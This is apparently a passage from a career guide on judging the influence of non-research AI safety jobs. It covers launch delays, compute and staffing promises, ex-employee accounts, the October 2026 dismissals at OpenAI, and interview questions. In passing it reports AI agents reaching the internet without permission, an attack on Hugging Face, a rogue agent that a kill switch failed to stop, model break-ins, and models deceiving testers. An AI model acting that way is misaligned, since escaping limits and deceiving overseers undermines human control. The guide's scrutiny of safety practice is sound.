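An Anthropic launch from February 2025 comes closer to showing cause and effect. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), relaying Bloomberg's reporting, reports that members of the safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. The model was about to launch, rivals were rushing to release their own, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less powerful than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

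Here the warning came before the decision to delay, the report names the person who decided, and it describes competitive pressure to launch but no attack or scandal that forced a delay. Amodei called the decision painful. The main weakness is that the story reflects well on Anthropic, and outsiders can't check what would have happened without the warning. The delay was also only a week. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy already provided for postponing a launch if the protections weren't ready, so the people who wrote the policy may deserve some of the credit. The report doesn't show whether anyone who gave the warning held a non-research job.

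Better evidence would include some of the following:

- a dated message in which a particular employee asks for the delay, from before the decision and preferably before any incident
- a launch schedule from before the objection, with an earlier date on it
- a record of the decision that gives the objection as a reason
- a close match between what the employee asked for and what the company did
- confirmation from someone who wanted to launch on time

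An account from a product manager who lost the argument is especially useful because that person has little reason to flatter the safety team. It also helps if the company's decision closely matches the reviewer's request. If a reviewer's memo asked for two more weeks and a limit on access, and the company granted exactly that, the memo is a more likely cause than general anxiety among executives.

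Most of this material is confidential, so a candidate will usually have only the order of events to judge by. The table shows that order for the cases above. "Unclear" means that the point can't be determined from public accounts.

| Case | What happened | Objection on record before the decision | Outside event or incident shortly before | Part played by a non-research job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
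| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Went ahead without the joint board's review | None reported | None reported | Unclear |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Went ahead after a reported nine days of testing | Unclear | None reported | Unclear |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Launched slightly late, after almost a week of tests | Yes, from the safety team | None reported | Possibly, through the written policy |
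| ChatGPT's adult mode, March 2026 | Shelved indefinitely | Yes, from staff, advisers and investors | Grok scandal; lawsuits against OpenAI | A vice-president objected; her effect is unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026 | Released with restrictions | Unclear | Yes, the attack on Hugging Face | Possibly, through access rules |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Release cancelled | Yes, from researchers | Yes, a model's unauthorised internet access | None reported |
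| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Pre-training delayed by at least six weeks | Unclear | No, according to Anthropic | None reported |

None of these cases shows that a person in a non-research job stopped or delayed a launch, though a policy manager's part could easily go unrecorded. A candidate is more likely to find evidence of influence in smaller decisions, such as limiting who gets a capability or adding a check on users' ages. Policy and safeguards staff often make these decisions, and fewer people are involved, so it is easier to establish who changed what.

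## Checking the budget, staff, computing power and testing time

A product policy manager might persuade executives to add an age check to a chatbot, but before the launch an engineer still has to build it and someone has to measure how often it mistakes a child for an adult. If executives approve eight such requests in a year and the engineers have time for only three, she has changed three products. Responsible AI staff have often complained of understaffed teams and short deadlines, so a candidate should expect some shortage and try to find out what is lacking.

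### What the job needs

Most non-research safety jobs depend on some mix of six resources:

- Staff she can assign. Without them she handles every case herself, and a week of urgent accounts leaves no time for the rule that would have prevented them.
- Engineers who will build what she asks for. She can forbid a type of request in the usage policy, but customers will go on making it until somebody writes a filter.
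- Money for outside testers. If nobody in the company knows enough about a risk, such as a particular kind of laboratory work, she has to guess or rely on the developers' own opinion.
- Computing power for tests. Without it she can try a few hundred prompts but not many thousands, so she will probably miss rare failures.
- Access to data and models. Without it she judges a launch from a summary that someone else wrote.
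- Days between a finished model and its launch. If there are too few, she can report a problem but engineers can't fix it in time.

With more computing power, a reviewer can run more tests and is more likely to catch rare dangerous behavior. If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts, she has about an 18% chance of seeing it in 200 tests and about a 95% chance in 3,000.

Plenty of one resource rarely makes up for a lack of another. OpenAI wrote in its August 2026 account of the Hugging Face attack that in late May an internal team had noticed agents posting on a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the first signs of an incident in July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI had the data, but it seems to have lacked someone with the time or the duty to interpret it and tell the right people.

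The shortage that matters most varies by job. An enforcement analyst mainly needs data and enough colleagues, while a cyber policy lead needs engineers. A launch reviewer can do little without testing time and computing power.

### The promise of 20%

OpenAI's Superalignment team did research, but it is the best-known case of a company promising resources for safety. OpenAI announced the team in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), with Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike in charge. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to controlling AI much smarter than people. It called the team its main basic research bet on the problem, but expected many other teams to contribute.

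Ten months later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never received the promised computing power, citing about half a dozen people familiar with its work. They said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for the chips that train and run AI models, though its budget never came close to 20%, according to Quartz. Leike also complained publicly about a lack of computing power when he resigned. OpenAI then folded the team into its wider research (Goldman, 2024). A later New Yorker investigation put the team's real share at 1% to 2%, according to a summary on the aggregator site daily.dev, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

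Kahn's sources are anonymous. OpenAI could also point out that it promised the computing power over four years and not only to this team, but those terms don't explain why it would refuse requests from a team so far below its share.

The promise was also vaguer than it sounded. The South China Morning Post described it as 20% of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which can easily be read as including chips the company had yet to buy. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips when it makes such a promise and a million three years later. If the promise covers only the chips it has "to date", the safety team gets 20,000, which is 2% of the later total. If it also covers later purchases, the team gets 200,000. A company could keep the smaller promise while its safety team's share of the chips shrank every year.

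A candidate who hears a figure like this should ask what share of what total it represents, by when, and who can withdraw it. The last question matters because safety staff compete with everyone else for the same chips. In April 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz that the company would not have enough computing power even for its top two product priorities (*OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). Mark Chen, its chief research officer, helps decide which ideas get computing power and has talked about ranking some 300 internal research projects, according to Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). The safety teams are also under him, so he can find chips for them quickly, and could probably take those chips back just as quickly for a training run that has fallen behind.

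### What the companies shifted in 2026

In an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 30 September 2026, Chen said OpenAI had moved between 5% and 10% of its computing power from training to safety work, including monitoring. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of the interview, he said OpenAI now monitors all its training runs as well as its released models. He also said the company would not let itself fall far behind the frontier, so it may reverse the shift if rivals pull ahead.

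Monitoring could account for most of the shift. OpenAI had said in August that its new safety monitoring added about 20% to the computing power it needed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026). If that 20% applies to work that uses 40% of the company's chips (an invented figure), monitoring takes up 8% of the total, which might be the whole shift. Monitoring is valuable, but a policy manager who hears that up to 10% has gone to safety shouldn't assume she can use those chips for her own tests.

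Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from teams that train and run its models. On 30 November the company said it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, calls this second group engineers. A hundred engineers would be 20% of the total at a company with 500 engineers and 2% at one with 5,000, so a candidate also needs to know how many engineers the company has.

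The table applies the same questions to all three commitments.

| Commitment | How much | Of what total | By when | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | 20% | Computing power secured by that date | Over four years | Executives, who reportedly refused the team's requests |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 5% to 10% | The company's computing power | Already moved, according to Chen | Unclear; probably Chen and those above him |
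| Anthropic, November 2026 | More than 100 staff, after dozens earlier | Unclear | Under way | Unclear |

Neither of the 2026 figures shows that policy, safeguards or governance staff gained anything. Writing access rules and preparing a launch decision take staff time, which more computing power doesn't provide. More computing power can even leave some staff worse off. If better monitoring raises the number of accounts flagged as suspicious from 200 to 400 a day and the company hires no more enforcement analysts, each analyst must spend half as long on each account or let a backlog grow.

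Anthropic's transfers look more useful to a non-research employee because some of the staff moved to safeguards. A policy lead who has waited months for a filter may now get it in weeks. But these are technical staff, and Mathur doesn't mention any new policy managers, analysts or governance staff to work with them. A candidate for one of those jobs should ask how many of the engineers will take requests from the team she would join.

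### Counting testing days

Staff and testing time are easiest to judge together, by working out how many launches a team can examine. Suppose a company launches 12 products a year, and its six-person launch review team gets ten working days with each product before launch. A proper examination takes 25 person-days of specialist work (a person-day is one person working for one day).

Only specialists can examine the launches. If two of the team's six people are specialists and the others coordinate reviews and write reports, the team has 20 person-days of specialist work in the ten-day period for each launch, which is too little to examine any of the 12 properly. Counting all six people gives 60 person-days per launch, which makes the team seem able to examine all 12 with time to spare.

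An annual budget would not show the shortage of testing time. Two specialists work about 440 days a year between them, and 12 examinations need only 300, but too few of the specialists' days fall between the completion of a product and its launch.

If launches don't overlap, either hiring a third specialist or extending each testing period from ten days to 13 would raise the number of proper examinations from none to 12. The table also shows the results when launches come in pairs that share the same ten days.

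| Specialists on the team | Person-days in each ten-day period | Launches examined if spread out | Launches examined if they come in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| 5 | 50 | 12 | 12 |

Small delays matter for the same reason. If three specialists get access to the model or the chips two days late, they have 24 person-days left, one fewer than they need. With the nine days that staff reportedly had for GPT-4o, they would finish with two person-days to spare.

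The example assumes that specialists can divide the work evenly and can't start early. In practice, they can write some tests before the model is ready, but other tests have to run one after another, so an extra person won't speed them up. An incomplete examination is still useful if the team covers the worst risk and records what it skipped. A candidate should find out who decides what to skip, since a product manager with a launch date might choose differently from the reviewer.

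The number of launches can also grow faster than the team. At ten days each, 24 launches a year would take 240 working days, roughly a full working year, so some would almost certainly overlap. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled is about capabilities, not launches, but it suggests that last year's workload may be a poor guide to next year's. WPXI reports that METR's researchers attribute much of the speed-up to help from AI. Testers can use that help too, so an examination that takes 25 person-days now may take fewer next year.

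A waiting period after training doesn't necessarily give safety staff more time to test a model before launch. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that safety work can start as soon as the company approves the model for internal use. Safety staff may therefore have less competition for the model in those two weeks. But the rule doesn't delay release, so a launch reviewer may not have 14 days before every launch. Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, wants a law that would make the wait 60 to 90 days for much more capable models.

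### Standing budgets and money after an incident

Companies commit resources to safety much more readily after something has gone wrong. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned top executives by email that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report carried by DT Next, says executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures. By the end of September, it was monitoring every training run and had moved computing power to safety work. It had also taken a quarter of its engineers off other projects to close security gaps, according to news.at's *Training von OpenAI-Modell aus Sicherheitsgründen gestoppt*, which cites the newspaper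 Welt am Sonntag.

OpenAI says it takes safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, but the employees asked for better monitoring in the spring and didn't get it, and the company suffered badly for this after the attack. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI until this autumn, has called its approach reactive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Anthropic also made changes quickly after disclosing its own models' break-ins in July. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a month of those changes.

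A candidate can tell a standing budget from an emergency one by asking for the team's headcount and computing power at three dates: a year before the company's last serious incident, a month after it, and now. Suppose a safeguards team had eight people before an incident, 30 a month later and 12 today. Its standing budget pays for about 12, even if the recruiter mentions the 30. If the incident was only two months ago, the current figure doesn't yet show how much of the increase will last, so the candidate has to look at how the company arranged it.

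Borrowed staff are the clearest sign that a safety team's extra resources are temporary. If an engineer's old manager still writes her performance review, or her old team has kept her place open, she will probably go back when a product falls behind. A permanent transfer usually comes with a new manager and new targets, and the old team gets permission to hire a replacement. Anthropic announced its transfers together with a training delay, which it says no incident prompted. It is too early to tell whether the transfers are permanent, because the teams that gave up engineers may want them back once training starts.

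It also helps to ask what happened to the team's resources the last time a major launch ran late. A budget that wasn't cut during that delay is safer than a larger one set up only a few months ago.

The company may have created the advertised job as part of its response to an incident, so a candidate should ask whether the post is approved permanently or only for one year. She should ask the same about the engineers who will work with her. Temporary resources can still help, because a safeguards manager with 20 borrowed engineers might build more in four months than her predecessor did in two years. But filters need updating as people find ways around them, so she should use some of those four months to get permanent funding for the people who will maintain what she builds.

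## Reading accounts from people who left and people who stayed

People who have worked at a company may know things its documents won't show, such as whether borrowed engineers went back to their old teams, or what an executive said when somebody objected to a launch date. Many of them have published essays, letters and interviews since 2024, and current staff may talk to a candidate privately. But each of them has reasons to mention some things and leave out others.

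### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who leave a company unhappy are more likely to write about it than people who leave for a shorter commute. Suppose 100 people leave, and 20 of them were unhappy with the company's approach to safety. If one in ten of the unhappy leavers speaks publicly and one in forty of the others does, there will be two complaints and two friendly accounts. Half of the public accounts are then complaints, though only a fifth of the leavers were unhappy.

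A list of departures is even weaker evidence, because it counts people the same way whatever their reasons for leaving. Fortune included John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, among the safety staff who left in 2024. Schulman said at the time that lack of support was not why he was leaving, and that OpenAI's leaders had been committed to alignment research. Jan Leike, who left three months earlier, complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

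Someone who has left can still describe how executives treated a particular objection, and she no longer depends on her old manager for a promotion. But her knowledge stops on her last day, and she may have been missing important meetings for months before that.

People who stayed know who makes the decisions now. But the company has in effect selected them for belief in those decisions, as 80,000 Hours warns, and many also own shares in it. An employee with $2 million in shares can give a candidate too rosy a picture without lying, if the money makes her find the company's explanations slightly more convincing.

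Most former employees say nothing in public. Some have nothing to complain about. Others want to protect friends who still work there, have signed confidentiality agreements, or want to avoid a legal dispute with their former employer.

### What David Robinson saw, inferred and proposed

David Robinson's account is especially relevant because his job at OpenAI was not research. He spent three and a half years there, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, according to The Indian Express. On 3 October 2026 he announced his resignation in an Atlantic essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*.

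Robinson's direct evidence is about pace. He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks the work needs. Twelve launches in three and a half years averages one every three and a half months, and as the person in charge of the safety reports, he would have noticed if the work behind them was rushed. He was probably less able to see decisions about training, because a safety report comes near the end of a launch.

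Robinson also cites the attack on Hugging Face and a later case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. OpenAI and METR have both published reports on the attack, so a candidate doesn't have to rely on his account of it.

Robinson infers that OpenAI's culture is the cause. The company releases a system, finds its problems and then strengthens the safeguards, an approach it calls iterative deployment. He thinks this makes periodic failures inevitable and that they are growing as models become more capable. He blames the optimism of people who, in a phrase Mint quotes, "have succeeded through their extreme confidence".

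Someone else could have watched the same 12 launches and blamed competition for the rush. If the cause is OpenAI's culture, a candidate with two offers may be better off at a rival, but if it is competition, she will probably find the same rush wherever she goes.

Robinson wants AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields, such as nuclear power and aviation. He also wants nobody to build significantly more capable systems until new science can ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching. A candidate who thinks the second proposal is unrealistic can still believe Robinson's account of the launches.

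OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also said it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. OpenAI had indeed held back a model, cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra only days before. But Robinson complains that the company acts after failures, and its main pauses in 2026 followed incidents. OpenAI would have answered him better with an example, with its date, of a costly precaution it took before anything went wrong.

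Robinson's complaint also fits the account of the two employees who say their emailed warnings about monitoring led to no new security measures before the attack on Hugging Face.

Robinson wanted his essay to have an effect. *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, on the minor news site Voice of Sikkim, reports that he hired a public relations firm, though he said he alone decided to speak out. This doesn't make the essay less accurate, but someone writing for a national magazine will choose material that interests its readers. A candidate would learn more from a page about one launch review, even if it were dull.

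### What Robinson's case shows about leverage

Unlike a new hire, Robinson had had years to earn colleagues' trust, had helped write the rules, and supervised the documents that outsiders read. According to Tom's Hardware, he felt he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental shift in the company's thinking, but found this nearly impossible because everything was moving so fast.

This is discouraging, but a culture is much harder to change than a decision. The press accounts of his essay don't mention any launch he tried to delay, so we can't tell from this case whether he won or lost such arguments. He may have had considerable influence over the text of the framework if the runner-up for his job would have left out an important duty.

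Influence over a document also differs from influence over a launch. Suppose the writer of a safety report insists on reporting that a model deceived its testers in 3% of trials. If the figure embarrasses executives, they may have engineers fix the model before releasing it, and the writer has changed the launch. If they publish the figure and release the model anyway, readers are better informed but the model is no safer. The framework has a similar limit, because it leaves the final decision to the chief executive, and OpenAI was already rewriting it in August 2026.

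The case gives a candidate good reason to turn down a job that would be worthwhile only if she could change OpenAI's culture. It gives her much less reason to turn down a job writing access rules or stopping misuse, since that work can be useful even if the culture stays the same.

Robinson may also have more influence now that he has left. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* (December 2026), Wiblin argued that staff should object loudly, and sometimes quit and speak in public. He thinks companies respond partly because many of their people want to do the right thing, and partly because the companies fear that staff will decide they work for "the bad guys" and leave.

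Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 may be an example of influence through leaving. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman endorsed the idea of "pacing" AI development soon after his warning went viral. But METR had published its report on the Hugging Face attack shortly before he resigned, so it is hard to tell how much his departure contributed. An employee can also use this kind of influence only once at each company, and it gives her a reason to make her account as alarming as the facts allow.

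### Four resignations with different complaints

Newspapers often put safety resignations in a single list, which hides how much the complaints differ.

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's executives on their readiness for artificial general intelligence, complained mainly about limits on publishing. In the post announcing his departure in October 2024, he accepted that a company may review what its staff publish, but wrote that the constraints had become too much for him. He also thought some of his research would do more good from outside the industry. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready for artificial general intelligence, but he didn't present his exit as a protest over rejected advice, and he still described work at OpenAI as a chance to have a large impact. His account should worry a policy candidate who wants to publish her own views, but it provides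 little evidence about whether executives listen.

Rosie Campbell had worked on Brundage's team and left soon after OpenAI broke it up. TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* reports that she was concerned about a shift in the culture after so many important colleagues had gone, and believed she could do more for safety elsewhere. Of the four complaints, hers comes closest to being about influence. It fits the interviews in which responsible AI staff said they depended on personal relationships and were set back whenever the company moved people around.

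Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 over advertising in ChatGPT and compared the company's path to Facebook's, according to Tech Brew (2026). OpenAI says it will label the ads and that they won't influence the chatbot's answers. Hitzig expects commercial incentives to weaken those promises. A candidate can compare her prediction with how OpenAI has handled advertising since then.

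Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in the same week. He warned in his letter that "the world is in peril" and said he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he didn't specify why he was leaving. He wrote of pressure to set aside what matters most, but he also said the peril went beyond AI, and he planned to study poetry. He could have left because the company ignored its safety staff or because he wanted a different life, so the letter gives a candidate little reason to change her estimate.

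### People who chose to join or stay

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, joined Anthropic in early 2025. Discussing the move on the 80,000 Hours podcast later that year, he argued, roughly, that a company near the front of AI development can develop safety measures that are cheap and practical enough for rivals to adopt. Other companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic wrote its first one, which gives his argument some support.

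Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, so he has an unusually large personal and financial stake in the company. He has been open about the marriage, and his argument could be right regardless. But his reasons for joining are only a forecast of the influence he would have. An account of a decision he tried to change, and what happened next, would be evidence of actual influence. Even then, an ordinary policy manager couldn't expect the same access without his reputation and connections.

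Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, makes a different case in his 2025 essay *Ten people on the inside*. He imagines a company that is rushing to build powerful AI and whose leaders care little about the risk of losing control of it. About ten of its employees do care. They have little computing power and can't slow anyone down, so they have to choose safety measures that need few resources and barely inconvenience their colleagues. Shlegeris thinks such a group could still matter, for example by collecting evidence that a model is dangerous or adding basic protections.

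Shlegeris's argument is mainly about technical staff, and Shlegeris wrote it as an outsider thinking about a hypothetical company. It is most useful to a non-research candidate whose job includes things she can do without anyone's permission. An enforcement analyst who finds a new kind of misuse can document it right away, but a launch reviewer can't delay a release by herself. Robinson's account doesn't contradict the argument, because Robinson wanted to change how the whole company thinks, which Shlegeris assumes the ten people can't do.

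Many people who stay are also unhappy. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, reports that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier in 2026. Jasmine Wang, a signatory, guessed that 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier AI companies had signed. If 9% of a company's staff signed, a random group of ten employees would include at least one signatory about 61% of the time. Recruiters don't pick at random, so meeting ten contented employees is weaker evidence that staff are happy than it would be if the ten had been chosen randomly.

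### OpenAI's exit agreements before May 2024

For several years, OpenAI gave departing employees a strong financial reason to keep quiet. It asked them to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them for life from criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. If they refused, they risked losing their vested equity, the stake in OpenAI they had already earned, which was often most of their pay.

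The practice went back to at least 2019. It became public in May 2024, when Kelsey Piper reported on it for Vox. Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing researcher, had refused to sign. Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then reported that his signature was on company documents that allowed OpenAI to do so. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

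Silence from people who left OpenAI between 2019 and May 2024 is therefore almost no evidence that they were content. Friendly accounts from those years also deserve somewhat less weight, because someone who had signed could praise her old team in public but not criticize it. Robinson, Brundage, Campbell and Hitzig all left after OpenAI had dropped the terms. They still had to keep its secrets, which may be one reason their public accounts give few details about particular decisions.

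### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff after investigating a suspected leak. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were researchers who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the third, Jasmine Wang, as a programme manager, so the case didn't involve only researchers.

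A month earlier, The Information, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. Security staff found that some of them had sent him disappearing messages on Signal.

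OpenAI says the three violated clear policies on sensitive information. OpenAI's research leaders said in a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* that the breach went beyond what the three had described, and that the company does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. They gave no details because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

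The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Greenblatt, whom METR had hired to help investigate the attack, denies being the source of the leak. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it.

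Wang says OpenAI fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked IT to remove it. In September she opened a sensitive message by accident and, according to the letter from the three, told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company objected to.

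Neither side disputes that Korbak and Balesni used Signal, which OpenAI had not approved, or that Wang opened an email that wasn't meant for her. The two sides disagree about whether confidential information left the company and about OpenAI's motive. Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning, but that is his inference. OpenAI could make its account more convincing by saying, without revealing any secrets, what sort of information each person mishandled.

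OpenAI has good reasons to guard its secrets. On 13 October the Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, whom it accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. That arrest is not evidence about whether the three fired researchers did anything wrong. OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak and he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

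Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they make it harder to learn from current OpenAI staff. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that in September Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. After his dismissal, he told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders. He has an interest in saying this, but thezvi observed in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that people at OpenAI had not commented on the dismissals at all. A candidate should therefore infer less from an employee's silence after October 2026 than from silence before then.

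Policy staff have particular reason to care, because their jobs often involve talking to regulators and outside evaluators. In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. That hasn't happened. METR was one of the four groups that signed agreements with OpenAI in November, though evaluators got much less access than Altman had promised.

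Outside pressure may make OpenAI more careful next time. Twenty House Democrats asked Altman in October to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

### How to weigh the accounts

Accounts count as separate evidence only if they are independent. Suppose a candidate thinks there is a 50% chance that a company ignores its safety staff, and that she is three times as likely to hear a certain complaint if it does than if it doesn't. One complaint raises her estimate to 75%. Three independent complaints raise it to about 96%. If all three people are repeating what one colleague told them, her estimate should stay at 75%. She can often find out whether accounts share a source by asking each person how they know.

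Closeness to the decision matters more than rank. A junior analyst who wrote a memo and received the reply is a better source on what happened to it than a vice-president who heard about it later. The same person can be close to one subject and far from another. Robinson, for example, knows a great deal about how OpenAI prepared its safety reports, but his view of what motivates its executives is partly guesswork.

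An account of a specific event is more useful than a general judgement because other people can confirm or deny it. If a former employee says that an executive rejected a request for two more weeks of testing in March, the candidate can ask someone else whether that happened. She can do little to check a former employee's claim that the culture is broken or a current employee's claim that leaders care deeply about safety.

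Agreement is most convincing between people who want different things. The three dismissed staff and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disagree about a lot, but they all say it is getting harder to monitor models by reading their reasoning, so a candidate can be fairly confident that it is. Statements that go against the speaker's interests are also valuable. The three had reason to describe OpenAI as a place that had always silenced people, yet they wrote in their letter that they could raise safety concerns and disagree openly until their dismissal. This is better evidence about OpenAI before October 2026 than the same claim from a recruiter.

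Few accounts do well in every respect. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* relies on five people who say staff repeatedly warned OpenAI's leaders about weak security. They also say that anyone with access to the company's code could see the workings of many of its projects, a detail that others could check. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security. But it also moved engineers to security work, in August according to one person familiar with the matter, which suggests that it had come to see a serious problem. The five are anonymous, so a reader can't tell whether they are independent. A candidate can give the warnings considerable weight, but much less to some staff's conclusion that management cared more about keeping up with rivals than about security, because that is an inference about motives.

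She should also consider how much of the company an account covers. OpenAI and Anthropic are large enough that a policy lead can have a manager who backs her while a launch reviewer in another department gets no reply to his emails. One specific story from the team she would join, even from someone who has never written publicly, may be more useful to her than all the famous resignation accounts.

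## Questions, references and contract terms before signing

People rarely volunteer specific stories about what happened to a team's advice, so a candidate has to ask for them. She will hear better ones if she works in four stages: public documents, interviews, references, and the period between offer and signing. If she has already read the company's safety framework, she doesn't need to use interview time asking who makes the final decision on a launch. She can check an interviewer's story with a reference, and save her requests until she has an offer.

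### Before the first interview

A candidate can start by reading the job advert, any older advert with the same title, the company's safety framework and the system card for one recent launch. She can then list each point in that launch where someone in the advertised job could have changed something. Most of these will be guesses, which she can check in the interviews.

80,000 Hours recommends judging a company's plans by costly signs, such as large expenditures and corporate deals, as well as by its statements. Some new evidence about complaints should also come from California's attorney general, who must begin publishing annual summaries of whistleblower reports by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. It isn't clear whether the summaries will name companies.

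80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who had applied for jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risks. The new role may have a different manager and no part in launches, so a candidate who gets such a suggestion should check the documents again.

### Ten questions for the interviews

The hiring manager can answer most of these questions. It is worth asking someone else on the team two or three of them to see whether the answers match.

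| Question | What it tests | A strong answer | An evasive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the last decision that the person in this job changed? | Leverage | The original plan, the objection, and what the company did instead | "We have a seat at every table" |
| Who last overruled the person in this job, and over what? | Whether people object, and who wins | A real case, with the senior person's title and reason | "We always reach consensus" |
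| When did the person in this job first hear about each of the last three launches? | Whether consultation comes in time | Three dates, and what could still change on each | "Very early" |
| Why is the post open? | Whether the job is new, temporary or hard to stay in | The date it became vacant and where the last person went | "We're growing fast" |
| What would the last person in the job say about it? | Whether the manager knows the job's frustrations and admits them | A real complaint, and an offer to put the two in touch | Warm praise and no complaint |
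| If I object to a launch and you disagree, what happens next? | Whether an objection can get past the manager | The next person's title, and a recent case that went there | "My door is always open" |
| Who writes my performance review, and what would make it a bad one? | Incentives | A standard she could meet in a year when she delayed something | "We reward impact" |
| What did engineers last build because this team asked for it, and how long did it take? | Resources | A particular filter or check, and a number of weeks | "Engineering is very supportive" |
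| What has gone wrong while the post was empty? | The difference the job makes | A decision that nobody checked, or work that had to wait | "Everyone has pitched in" |
| Whom may I talk to outside the company, and who has to approve it? | Freedom to work with regulators and evaluators | A written rule and the approver's title | "Use your judgement" |

If nobody has overruled a launch reviewer in two years, she may be very persuasive, or she may have stopped objecting, so the record alone doesn't show how much influence she has. The candidate can find out which is true by asking what she objected to in that time.

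Asking the manager what went worse while the job was vacant comes closest to measuring its influence. If it has been vacant for six months and the manager can't think of anything, the next person may do useful work without changing many decisions. For a new post, the candidate can ask which past decision would have gone differently if the job had existed.

"Use your judgement" is a risky answer for policy staff who ask what they can share with outside evaluators, because a written rule protects an employee better than a manager's trust. OpenAI and the three employees it dismissed in October 2026 still disagree about what the employees could share.

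### When confidentiality limits the answer

A manager has good reasons to leave out unreleased models, customers' names, security weaknesses and colleagues' personal affairs. She can usually still describe what happened without revealing secrets, as in "Last spring a reviewer asked for two more weeks, the vice-president gave her one, and we launched without one of the features." The candidate can make this easier by saying she only wants to know who decided and what changed, not confidential details. If the manager still can't answer, the candidate can ask about an older launch or a smaller decision.

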